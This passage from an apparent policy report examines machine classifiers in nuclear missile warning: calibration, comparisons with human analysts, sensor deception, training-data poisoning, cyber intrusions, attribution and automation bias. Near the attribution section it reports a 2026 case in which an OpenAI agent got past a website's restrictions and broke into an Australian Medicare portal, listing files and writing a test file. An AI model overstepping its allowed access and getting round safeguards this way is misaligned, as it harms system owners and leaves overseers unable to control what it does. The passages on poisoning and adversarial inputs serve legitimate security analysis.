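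A badly calibrated score could hide how little evidence there is after five seconds. For example, a classifier trained on data in which half the cases were attacks would turn a likelihood ratio of 12 into a score of 0.92.

An early-warning system can keep collecting evidence for more than five seconds. The Pentagon's five-second limit applies to processing delay, and waiting 37 seconds uses about 2% of an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight.

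The simple sum is valid only if each observation adds independent evidence, and infrared images taken a second apart may all show the same patch of sunlit cloud. Software that treated them as independent would add 0.5 every second, so a 20-second reflection would push the total past the threshold. After the first few images, more from the same satellite may add very little evidence. A radar detection could add a great deal at once, but only after the missile has risen above the radar's horizon.

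### What a crisis changes

A crisis changes the base rate, which a score may have built into it without anyone noticing. If attacks and harmless events look the same in use as they did in training, Bayes' rule gives a simple correction:

**corrected odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of an attack in use ÷ odds of an attack in the training data)**

Suppose a well-calibrated classifier, trained on data that were half attacks, gives an alarm a score of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. If the real odds of an attack before the alarm are 1 to 1,000,000, the corrected probability of an attack is about 1 in 10,000. If a crisis raises those odds to 1 to 1,000, the corrected probability is 9%, even though the sensor data and raw score are the same. Software with the peacetime correction built in would understate the danger in a crisis by a factor of about 900, but nobody knows the right correction for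 a crisis.

Crises also change the inputs, which the correction does not address. Forces disperse, exercises multiply, conventional missiles may already be flying, and crews may run their sensors in unusual modes. In most of the experiments with shifted data, confidence rose relative to accuracy. The higher chance of an attack could therefore make a score calibrated in peacetime too low, while the unfamiliar data could make it too high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

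Designers could at least separate the two problems by having the software display a likelihood ratio and asking the officers to supply the base rate. The officers would then have to state how likely they thought an attack was before the alarm, and they could revise that estimate as the crisis developed. The ratio could still be badly wrong on unfamiliar data.

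## How classifiers compare with human analysts

The claim that a classifier is more confident than an analyst can mean that it outputs a higher confidence score, that it is better at distinguishing attacks from harmless events, or that its higher score is justified. People often confuse these meanings, but a classifier can output a higher score without sorting alarms any better.

### Three meanings of "more confident"

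Suppose an analyst and three programs look at the same 200 alarms, of which 100 are real attacks. Each marks 100 alarms as probable attacks and gives those 100 the same probability.

| | Real attacks among the 100 marked alarms | Stated probability | Discriminates better than the analyst? | Number justified by calibration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 70 | 0.70 | – | Yes |
| Program A | 70 | 0.95 | No | No |
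| Program B | 90 | 0.99 | Yes | No |
| Program C | 90 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |

All three programs give higher scores than the analyst. Program A sorts the alarms no better than she does, and copying her verdicts while replacing 0.70 with 0.95 would reproduce it. Program B is useful for ranking alarms because it flags 20 more of the real attacks than she does, but its score implies odds of 99 to 1 when the true odds are 9 to 1. Only Program C's score could safely be used directly in a decision.

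Nobody can tell these programs apart by looking at a single alarm. If the software gives a probability of 0.95 and the analyst gives 0.70, a commander needs to know how often each has been right about similar alarms. Even Program C's 0.90 would be far too high in a queue where attacks were much rarer.

### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has rules for how analysts express certainty. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which is how well founded she thinks her judgement is, given her sources, her reasoning and her understanding of the subject. A classifier's score combines likelihood and confidence.

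The directive sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). To avoid confusion, it forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst who followed it might write, "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because the radar has been out of service for an hour." A classifier might give a score of 0.3 both to that alarm and to an ambiguous track that two working sensors had followed for several minutes, although a commander would have good reason to wait for the radar only in the first case.

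These rules came after a serious failure, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. National Intelligence University notes in a short paper on confidence statements that the estimate used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress told the agencies to check whether their products properly expressed uncertainty or confidence, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, an official summary.

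The seven bands can make a classifier look more confident than an analyst. The highest band stops at 99%, so if software outputs 0.9999, the analyst has no term for a number that high, even if their assessments agree. The lower end is a bigger problem for rare attacks. If a satellite signal raises the chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, the odds have grown a thousandfold, but both figures are below the lowest band, "almost no chance".

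ICD 203 governs written intelligence products, and warning crews may use other terms. The War on the Rocks commentary linked launch under attack to "medium or high confidence" of a threat. That phrase could mean that an attack is probable, that the evidence is good, or both.

### Underconfident analysts in Canada

Few intelligence agencies measure the accuracy of their forecasts, but one Canadian unit did. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached a number from 0 to 10 to each forecast. For example, they gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts then judged what had happened.

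The analysts distinguished events that happened from those that didn't very well. Their forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94, which means there was about a 94% chance that they had given a randomly chosen event that happened a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Senior analysts scored 0.95 and junior analysts 0.91.

The analysts were also well calibrated but underconfident. They gave probabilities too close to 50%, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts learn to be cautious because they must defend their work to managers and sceptical readers. In Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, they add a simpler reason, that people who are usually right have little room to be overconfident.

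To correct the forecasts, Mandel and Barnes used a formula that makes every probability more extreme. In odds, it is:

**corrected odds = (stated odds)^2.2**

The correction changes a stated probability of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1) to 0.92 (odds of about 11 to 1). This is the same operation as temperature scaling for a two-label classifier, though developers usually use temperature scaling to make scores less extreme. The correction cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

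A program with the same evidence as one of these analysts could therefore correctly state 0.92 where she said 0.75. Raising all the odds to the same power leaves the forecasts in the same order, so the program would not need a better sensor or better discrimination. If acting wrongly is ten times worse than failing to act, the expected-cost rule sets the threshold for acting at 91%, and only the program's forecast would justify action.

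Applying this correction to warning officers would be rash. Mandel and Barnes chose the exponent of 2.2 using the same forecasts they measured the improvement on, and they advise other organisations not to copy it without studying their own record. The formula would turn an officer's estimate of a 10% chance of attack into 0.8%, which would understate the danger more than twelvefold if she was already well calibrated. When Mandel and Barnes rounded the corrected values to fit the unit's scale, 0.1 became 0, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

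The Canadian forecasts also differ from judgments about alarms in ways that probably make the analysts look better. Analysts were predicting events months ahead, often consulted colleagues, and had their forecasts reviewed by managers. The published variance suggests that either about 40% or about 60% of the forecast events happened, so the analysts didn't have to estimate the chances of extremely rare events. The main results exclude the fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were unclear, although the scores remained good when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial credit.

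*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". It again found good discrimination and underconfidence, and no sign that the analysts had done well mainly because the topics were easy. By contrast, the political experts in Philip Tetlock's study, which Mandel and Barnes use for comparison, were overconfident. The best experts' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian unit's, though the two groups answered different questions. It is unknown whether missile-warning officers are underconfident or overconfident, and a classifier's higher score is easier to justify if they are underconfident.

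### NET-VISA and the search for nuclear explosions

Nuclear-explosion monitoring provides a rare public test of software against analysts on data from a global warning network. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) collects signals from seismic stations, and its data centre in Vienna works out which earthquakes and explosions caused them. In *NET-VISA*, Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) describe a program they built for this job. The data centre's existing program, Global Association, missed nearly a third of the events in the size range of interest, and about half of the events it reported were spurious. Analysts corrected its list by hand.

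Each station records an "arrival" when the ground's recent shaking exceeds its longer-term average by a set ratio. A week's data contain about 120,000 arrivals, of which as many as 90% are false. The hard part is deciding which arrivals at some 120 stations came from the same event. The Global Association software grouped them using rules of thumb.

NET-VISA is not a neural network. It applies Bayes' rule to an explicit model of how often and where events occur, how likely each station is to detect a wave from an event of a given size and distance, how large the measurement errors are, and how often each station records false arrivals. The program proposes an event, assigns arrivals to it, and calculates a score:

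**score = probability that the event happened and caused these arrivals ÷ probability that there was no event and the arrivals have other causes**

It then adjusts the event's place, time and size to raise the score, and deletes the event if the score stays below 1. A station that should have detected the event but recorded nothing counts as evidence against it. Older methods typically ignored these missing detections.

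The table compares the two programs with the analysts' bulletins. The developers ran the one-week test, and the data centre ran the other two tests using its own, looser rules for deciding whether two events matched.

| Test | Events in the analysts' bulletin | Global Association found | NET-VISA found | Global Association's reports not in the bulletin | NET-VISA's reports not in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
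| One week, March 2009 | 832 | 70% | 88% | about half | about half |
| Three months from June 2012 | 7,898 | 75% | 86% | 52% | 50% |
| 27.5 hours after Japan's 2011 earthquake | 1,078 | 69% | 80% | 38% | 2% |

In the developers' test, NET-VISA cut the number of missed events by about 60%. In the data centre's three-month test, the cut was 45%, or 55% excluding 340 events that neither program could have found because the automatic software had not picked out enough of their signals. Analysts had an advantage with these events because they found the signals by examining the recordings themselves. Arora (2013) told a CTBTO conference that NET-VISA could reduce missed events by a factor of two to three, and in the data centre's test the factor was about two.

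NET-VISA helped most when there was little evidence. Both programs found every event that was surrounded by stations, but when all the stations were on one side, NET-VISA found 77% of events and Global Association found 49%. With few arrivals, NET-VISA gains more from using information about where earthquakes usually happen and which stations detected nothing.

The aftershock result is more surprising, because NET-VISA's model assumes that events occur independently and at a steady rate. After the 2011 earthquake, aftershocks near Japan alone were five times as frequent as events normally are across the whole Earth. NET-VISA still found more events than Global Association and reported almost no spurious ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that many of the aftershocks were large enough for stations across the network to detect. Much of the model also depends on how seismic waves travel through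 the Earth, which had not changed. To keep up with the aftershocks, the data centre had to run NET-VISA on a machine with 160 processor cores.

### When analysts write the answer key

These tests treat the analysts' bulletin as the truth, so if a program detects a real event that the analysts missed, it is counted as a false detection. Arora and colleagues noticed that some of NET-VISA's highest-scoring events were missing from the bulletin, which made the program look extremely overconfident. They checked its reports against catalogues from regional networks, which have many more stations.

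In the continental United States, the regional catalogue listed 132 events for the week, and the analysts' bulletin included four of them. NET-VISA reported 21 events there, 19 of which were in the catalogue. Much of its apparent overconfidence therefore came from gaps in the bulletin. NET-VISA did less well in Japan, where it found only slightly more events than the analysts, and 17% of its reports matched nothing in the catalogue. Every event the analysts listed in either country was real.

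The analysts might have found more events if they had been looking for small ones, but they started from Global Association's list and did not search systematically for what it had missed. In a later test, analysts reviewed 116 NET-VISA events, drawn from three days, that were absent from their bulletin. They accepted 42 as real, but only six were recorded well enough to qualify for the bulletin that the data centre sends to governments.

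These results show that NET-VISA discriminates better than the older program and finds some events that analysts miss. Showing that its scores are calibrated would still require checking them against an independent catalogue.

Most of the events were also earthquakes, and finding an event is a different task from recognising a nuclear explosion. A secret test might take place where earthquakes are rare, which would lower its score. This barely affected North Korea's 2013 nuclear test, whose improbable location contributed −12.7 to a total of 821.5 on NET-VISA's logarithmic scale. But there is much less evidence for a faint event. One real event that Arora and colleagues examined scored only about 13, so a less likely location could have led the program to delete it.

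*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reported that the UN had proposed NET-VISA as the treaty's new production system, but NET-VISA first entered service as a supplement to Global Association. The data centre has run it alongside the older program since July 2017. In January 2018, all the analysts began checking NET-VISA's additional events after finishing Global Association's list. Global Association still produced the standard list in early 2020. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) tested a newer version of NET-VISA, configured to represent the full operational system, and judged it by a human analyst's review. This suggests that the CTBTO was still deciding in 2023 whether to replace Global Association, and it may have done so since.

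### No comparable test for missile warning

No government or contractor seems to have published a comparison of classifiers with human analysts for missile warning. Northrop Grumman tested its false-track filter against an archive of labelled tracks, not against crews judging the same tracks. The Space Force has described a junior specialist who always outperformed an automated system, but the account covers only one person and doesn't name the task.

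The Space Force could probably run a proper test with archived tracks that the developers had not used for training. Crews and software would get the same sensor data and time limit, and both would state a probability that each track was a missile. To establish what each track was, the testers would need evidence from outside the warning system, such as a foreign government's announcement or wreckage. If they used the crews' original labels, they would repeat the problem with the seismic bulletin. They could learn whether the software's higher score for "missile launch" was justified, but they would learn almost nothing about "nuclear attack".

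### Where each has the advantage

A classifier does best with many labelled cases, stable data and quick feedback. NET-VISA had more than 8,000 labelled events from two and a half months of the analysts' bulletin, and the data centre later updated many of NET-VISA's parameters every week. Telling a missile from a forest fire comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, at least in peacetime.

Feedback helps people as well. Mandel and Barnes cite weather forecasters and bridge players, who soon find out whether they were right, as very well-calibrated experts. But software can learn from far more cases than a person could remember, and it can weigh evidence the same way throughout a night shift.

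An analyst has the advantage when the answer depends on something outside the sensor data. She may know that a satellite's pointing has been unreliable since its last adjustment, and discount its report. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who judged the 1983 satellite alarm false, had similar doubts about his system. An analyst may also recognise that a track is unlike any she has seen, while a neural network may give it a high score. But unfamiliar conditions do not always favour people, as the aftershock test showed. A model built on well-understood physics can handle familiar kinds of events in unusually large numbers, while a crew facing hundreds of tracks at once may not cope.

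It is doubtful how much analysts gain from knowing the political context, such as whether a country is holding an exercise or its leaders have an obvious reason to attack. In Tetlock's study of political forecasts, the better statistical models easily beat even the best human forecasters. Such models need past cases of what they predict, however, and there has never been a nuclear attack on North America. For the same reason, an analyst's confidence about an attack is no better tested than a classifier's.

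### Giving the model the context too

Developers could give a model much of the context that an analyst uses. Exercise notices, maintenance logs and intelligence reports are all text or data, and the Defense Innovation Unit already wants software that combines intelligence reports with sensor readings. If a country announces a test launch, a program could match the notice to the track faster than any officer. Some of the analyst's present advantage therefore comes only from access to information that the software hasn't been given.

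Some of the context that explains an alarm is never recorded. One security team investigated a surge of test messages without having been told about the new tool that caused it. An analyst can telephone a radar site and ask whether anything unusual has happened. Designers could let a software agent send the same question, but someone at the site would still need time to answer it.

Deciding how much weight to give the context is harder. Suppose the sensor data have a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the intelligence reports imply starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000, the probability of an attack is about 1%. If they imply 1 to 10,000, it is 50%. The model has no past attacks to learn from, so its developers have to choose the starting odds, or a language model has to infer them from the reports. The software may apply the assumption more consistently than a person would, but if it put the probability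 at 50% and an analyst put it at 1%, the disagreement would show only that they had started from different guesses.

Developers could use missile launches to test the value of political reporting. Countries fire hundreds of missiles a year, and it usually becomes clear afterwards whether a launch was a test, a training exercise or a strike. A model and human analysts could each estimate the chance of a strike with and without the reporting. If the reporting raised the model's calibration and discrimination above the analysts', the model's higher confidence about conventional strikes would be justified. Extending that confidence to a nuclear attack would require assuming that the same signs precede both.

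## Deceived sensors and intrusions into warning networks

The false alarms described so far mostly had accidental causes, such as sunlit clouds or a misconfigured printer. An adversary can cause errors deliberately, so error rates measured on ordinary events are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform under attack. A classifier that mislabels one ordinary event in 10,000 may mislabel every event designed to fool it.

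### Four ways to change a label

An adversary can use decoys and spoofed signals without access to the warning system, because these only have to reach its sensors. Armies have built dummy tanks and aircraft since at least the Second World War, and false satellite-navigation signals now often mislead ships and airliners near war zones. Launch detection is harder to fool, because the most convincing way to imitate a rocket motor's heat is to fire another rocket. Designers have long fitted missiles with lightweight decoys that follow the same path through space as the warheads. But these decoys arrive with a real attack, so they distort a radar's count of warheads more than they affect whether the event is classified as an attack.

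Decoys are much cheaper for a network intruder, who can set off harmless alerts to hide the one that matters. If analysts check 200 alerts a day in order of risk, 1,000 planted alerts ranked above the real one will delay its review by five days.

An adversary can also make a classifier err by altering an input so slightly that a person would barely notice. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, describes image classifiers that researchers induced to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. The adversary needs to know the classifier or have a similar one to practise on, and must also get the altered signal to the sensor or into the data behind it. Tamburrini's examples come from the laboratory, and he says only that nobody can rule out such mistakes in early warning. A researcher can change individual pixels in a photograph, but a missile designer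 can adjust little except the motor and its fuel to change how a plume looks from 36,000 kilometres away. Intrusion detection is more exposed because criminals control every byte of their malicious programs and can often buy the commercial scanners they want to evade. They routinely rework the programs until the scanners fail to detect them.

Corrupting the training data requires either write access to the archive or a way to supply examples that someone else will mislabel. The damage can be hard to detect. Suppose an archive of 100,000 tracks includes 50 from a rare type of missile, and an intruder relabels 40 of them as false tracks. This changes only 0.04% of the labels, so overall accuracy hardly changes, but the classifier learns to discard that type of missile. A test on tracks held back from the same archive would probably not reveal the problem, because most of the relevant test labels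 would be wrong too.

Spammers have tried to train Gmail's filter on false labels by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. No similar attack on a missile-warning archive is publicly known. An adversary might not need access to an archive, since other countries record its test launches. It could in principle use those launches to mislead them about what its missiles normally look like.

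Compromising the software usually requires the most access but gives the most control, because the intruder can change the label itself or what the crew sees. There is good evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. The Stuxnet virus, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators falsely reassuring readings, as James Acton recounts in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020). In 2020, investigators found that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds network-management software, which up to 18,000 customers had installed. Those customers included the US Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, though the department said the malware had reached only its business networks.

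It is unclear how far such cases apply to nuclear warning. Tamburrini notes that military contractors use commercial hardware and software that hackers can also obtain and study. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that it is hard to gain remote access to nuclear command systems and control them covertly. The closest public case may be the American operations against North Korean missile tests, though these were aimed at missiles rather than the sensors that detect them. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the operations as targeting command, telemetry and guidance systems.

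Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that cyberattacks that exploit trust in data carry the greatest risk of escalation. She also warns that highly centralised processing, though efficient, can give an opponent a reason to escalate deliberately. A single classifier that fused every sensor's data would concentrate processing in one target. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) adds that developers of advanced AI models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Neither group is therefore well placed to find the weak points alone.

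### An intruder whose purpose is unknown

If technicians find an unfamiliar program on a network that carries missile warnings, somebody may have put it there to copy data, to prepare for a later attack, or to interfere with warnings now. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) explains why the early traces of all three can look alike.

Most powerful cyberattacks need long preparation inside the target network, which armed forces call "operational preparation of the environment". An intruder preparing an attack does much the same things as a spy, such as getting in, mapping the system and securing a way back. An intrusion's purpose may also change, and there is some evidence that the one behind Ukraine's 2015 blackout began as espionage. A 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science describes moving from surveillance to attack as a matter of pressing a key.

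Small-scale tests or a burst of communication with the implanted program may point to an attack rather than espionage. The program's presence in industrial controls may also point to an attack, because these are a less likely target for ordinary spying. But routine espionage can involve bursts of communication too, and an attack may come without any of these signs.

According to Acton, even proof that a program could only copy data would not show that the network was safe, because an intruder could use the same vulnerability to insert a more harmful program until technicians find and fix it. Investigations like those at the Illinois computing centre take weeks, so a warning crew would probably have to judge an alarm without knowing the intruder's purpose.

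### Acton on entangled systems

Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, is best known for his work on "entanglement", which arises because many of the satellites, radars and communication links that serve nuclear forces also support conventional operations. His *For Better or for Worse* (2019) argues that in a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China, each side would have sound military reasons to attack such systems, and that these attacks would also damage the other's nuclear command system.

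The SBIRS satellites tracked the conventional missiles that Iran fired in 2024, so an opponent planning a conventional missile attack would have a reason to disable the satellites. Doing so would also weaken American warning of a nuclear attack, and Washington might conclude that one was coming. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of US policy, listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might draw a nuclear response.

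He expects the danger to grow. Weapons that can reach these systems are improving, the United States now relies more on dual-use equipment and has cut back on spares to save money, and all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include such attacks.

Cyber operations add three ways to make the same mistake. A state might take espionage for an attack, malware meant for a conventional network might spread to a nuclear one, or the victim might blame the wrong country. The intruder may think the operation was fairly harmless. Acton also describes how a state could suspect an attack without any intrusion. If it believes its opponent's hackers are good enough to leave no trace, finding nothing will not reassure it. When an ageing component fails, operators may be tempted to blame hackers, particularly if they would otherwise be held responsible.

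Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa reject the theory of entanglement in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (2021). They object that its supporters rarely explain why a leader would respond to a threatened arsenal by starting a nuclear war. The usual answer is that the leader must use the weapons or lose them, which Kroenig and Massa call a false dilemma because leaders almost always have other options. They also examine the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and find no case in which dual-use systems led to nuclear escalation.

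This is a strong objection to the idea that entanglement would push a leader straight into launching. It has less force against misinterpreted warning, which does not depend on a fear of being disarmed. Acton also worries about lesser steps, such as nuclear threats or the dispersal of mobile missiles, that make nuclear use more likely later. And the historical record is short. If entanglement could have led to nuclear use in 20 independent confrontations but never did, the risk in each could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

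Some experimental evidence supports Kroenig and Massa. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players and found that uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first. But players know they will survive a wrong decision, so the result is only moderately reassuring.

Experts also disagree about how vulnerable the systems are. Acton cites three Russian specialists, one of them a former general in the Strategic Rocket Forces. They judged that Russia's nuclear command systems were isolated and probably safe from cyberattack, but considered the radio links to early-warning satellites more vulnerable. Another Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

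### Buchanan on defensive hacking

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan argues that even before a war, states often break into foreign networks for defensive reasons, but the victims are unlikely to see it that way. According to a review in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, attackers have to break in well before an attack, and defenders also benefit from breaking in. States therefore enter foreign networks whenever they can, while treating intrusions into their own as threats.

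Buchanan gave an example in an interview with Alyza Sebenius (2017). In the 2000s, the United States hacked Chinese hackers to learn how they worked, and used what it found to improve its own defences. Buchanan wondered how the Chinese would have interpreted this if they had discovered it.

American officials have jumped to similar conclusions. In 1998 and 1999, Russian intruders entered unclassified US networks in an operation known as Moonlight Maze. Buchanan and Cunningham treat it as intelligence collection, but the deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". Meanwhile, the United States hacked into Russian computers to gather intelligence about the intruders.

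One objection to Buchanan is that cyber threats are not existential. According to *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of his book, he replies that a threat doesn't have to be existential to provoke a response. A better objection is that researchers have looked for escalation after cyberattacks and found very little. In one survey, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Liu Yangyue, a Chinese scholar, used similar evidence to argue that states do not automatically assume the worst when someone attacks their networks.

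Buchanan and Cunningham take this evidence seriously, but point out that none of it comes from a military crisis between great powers with modern cyber forces, since none had occurred by 2020. They found that American policymakers recognised the danger of espionage being mistaken for attack preparation. Chinese military authors acknowledged that the two were hard to tell apart, but did not discuss how this might cause a crisis to escalate. The two countries also had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed", and the evidence hardly supports a stronger claim in either direction.

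### Combining a warning with a known intrusion

A known intrusion is a reason both to doubt an alarm and to believe it, because it makes a false warning more likely but may also be a sign that an attack is coming.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an attack before any alarm are 1 to 100,000. The warning system detects every real attack and gives a false warning one time in a million. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000,000 and raises the odds of an attack to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

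Now suppose technicians have found an intruder in the network, and that this makes a false warning 10,000 times likelier. The chance of one rises from one in a million to one in 100, and the warning's likelihood ratio falls to 100. The odds after the warning are then only 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%. If such an intrusion is also ten times likelier before an attack than at other times, the odds rise to 1 to 100, or about 1%. The full calculation is:

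**odds of an attack = odds before either discovery × likelihood ratio of the intrusion × likelihood ratio of the warning, given the intrusion**

The last term is the easiest to get wrong. A classifier trained and calibrated on an uncompromised network would still output 0.91, because nothing in its inputs indicates that there is an intruder.

The drop to 1% assumes that the intruder can interfere with warnings. If the crew doesn't know whether he can, the chance of a false warning is an average over the two possibilities. The table still assumes that an intrusion is ten times more likely before an attack.

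| Chance that the intruder can interfere with warnings | Likelihood ratio of the warning | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (he can only copy data) | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 50% |
| 10% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | 1% |

So the same discovery could raise the probability from 91% to 99% or cut it to 1%, depending on what the intruder can do, which is what the early traces are least likely to reveal. Two careful officers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same alarm and intrusion without either making an arithmetic error.

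An intrusion without a warning is much less alarming, because on these numbers it raises the odds of an attack only to 1 to 10,000. But the crew should also be less reassured by silence, because an attacker would have more reason to blind a warning system than to set it off. Suppose the system normally misses one attack in 100, but the intruder's tampering makes it miss 90 in 100. Silence would normally reduce the odds of an attack to 1 to 10 million. After the intrusion, it would reduce them only to about 1 to 11,000, which is still low but about 900 times higher.

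At this point, the crew most needs evidence that the intruder could not have altered. If a radar on a separate network also reports a missile, and that report has a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the odds rise from 1:100 to 10:1, which is again a probability of 91%. But dual phenomenology protects against tampering only if the sensors use separate networks as well as different physics.

### Who was behind it

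Logs may be enough to support labeling somebody's actions on a network "malicious". Attributing those actions to a particular state requires different evidence, about who carried them out and on whose orders, which usually takes longer to collect. A high score for "malicious" is almost no evidence that a particular state was responsible.

In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered that intruders had entered military logistics and communications networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said that officials had assumed Iraq was responsible. The general in charge of information operations worried that the intruders could disrupt a deployment. But the investigation, known as Solar Sunrise, traced the break-in to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. The timing made Iraq a reasonable suspect, but officials were wrong to treat it as the likely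 culprit before they had much evidence.

Solar Sunrise misled investigators by coincidence, but the makers of Olympic Destroyer planted false clues. The malware disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of it resembled code used by North Korean hackers, and some analysts saw links to Chinese groups. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that one apparently strong link to North Korea did not match the rest of the program, which showed that it was forged. In 2020 the United States charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

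A clue that is easy to forge is weak evidence, even if it looks specific. Suppose a certain code pattern appears in 90% of North Korean attacks and, by accident, in one in 1,000 attacks by anyone else. Finding the pattern then gives a likelihood ratio of 900 in favor of North Korea. If one in ten other attackers would copy the pattern on purpose, the ratio falls to about 9. A classifier trained on past attacks would learn the ratio of 900, and an adversary who knew this could exploit it by copying the pattern.

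In June 2026, an AI agent with no state behind it broke into an Australian government server. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test of its capabilities. When a website blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way around the restrictions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

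An analyst who found these traces at the time could reasonably have called them malicious. The agent had gone past a refusal, looked around and checked that it could write to the server, as a human intruder preparing an attack might. But its task was to answer a question about health spending. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", and its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

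The government did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing its agents' past activity, so much of what the public knows about the agent's purpose comes from the company that ran it. OpenAI emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

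The portal held health statistics and was unrelated to defence. But if a similar agent wandered into a military network during a crisis, investigators might have to rely on the traces it left for weeks before its operator emailed them. A classifier that could choose only among known state hacking groups would have no correct option.

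## How analysts respond to machine labels

An analyst can accept a label, check it or ignore it, and she can choose wrongly even when nobody has tampered with the sensors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking because the machine has raised no alert. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert, such as reporting a missile because the software labelled a false track as one. An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag, such as an intruder who left traces in the logs.

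People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a system that is right. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgment despite evidence that the software does better. In a warning centre, the crew may simply have stopped believing the system because it has raised so many false alarms.

### The flight-simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they had 80 students use a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer aid that prompted them to act. They told the students that their instruments were always right, and warned those with the aid that the aid was not.

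Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes in more detail an experiment with the same design and matching results. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over eight flights, they had to respond to 100 events. The aid did not report six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions.

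Even so, the aid improved performance overall. On the 88 events it handled properly, students with the aid responded correctly 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those without it. Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 89 correct responses and the others 84, so a manager who looked only at those averages would consider the aid a success.

On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time (the true figure was 94%), yet many still followed it when their gauges contradicted it. Warning analysts that a classifier makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them check its labels.

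Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulation described by Aviation Today, nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire. The same pilots said afterwards that the message alone would not have justified a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer may therefore sincerely but wrongly say that she checked the radar before accepting a label.

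### Why people stop checking

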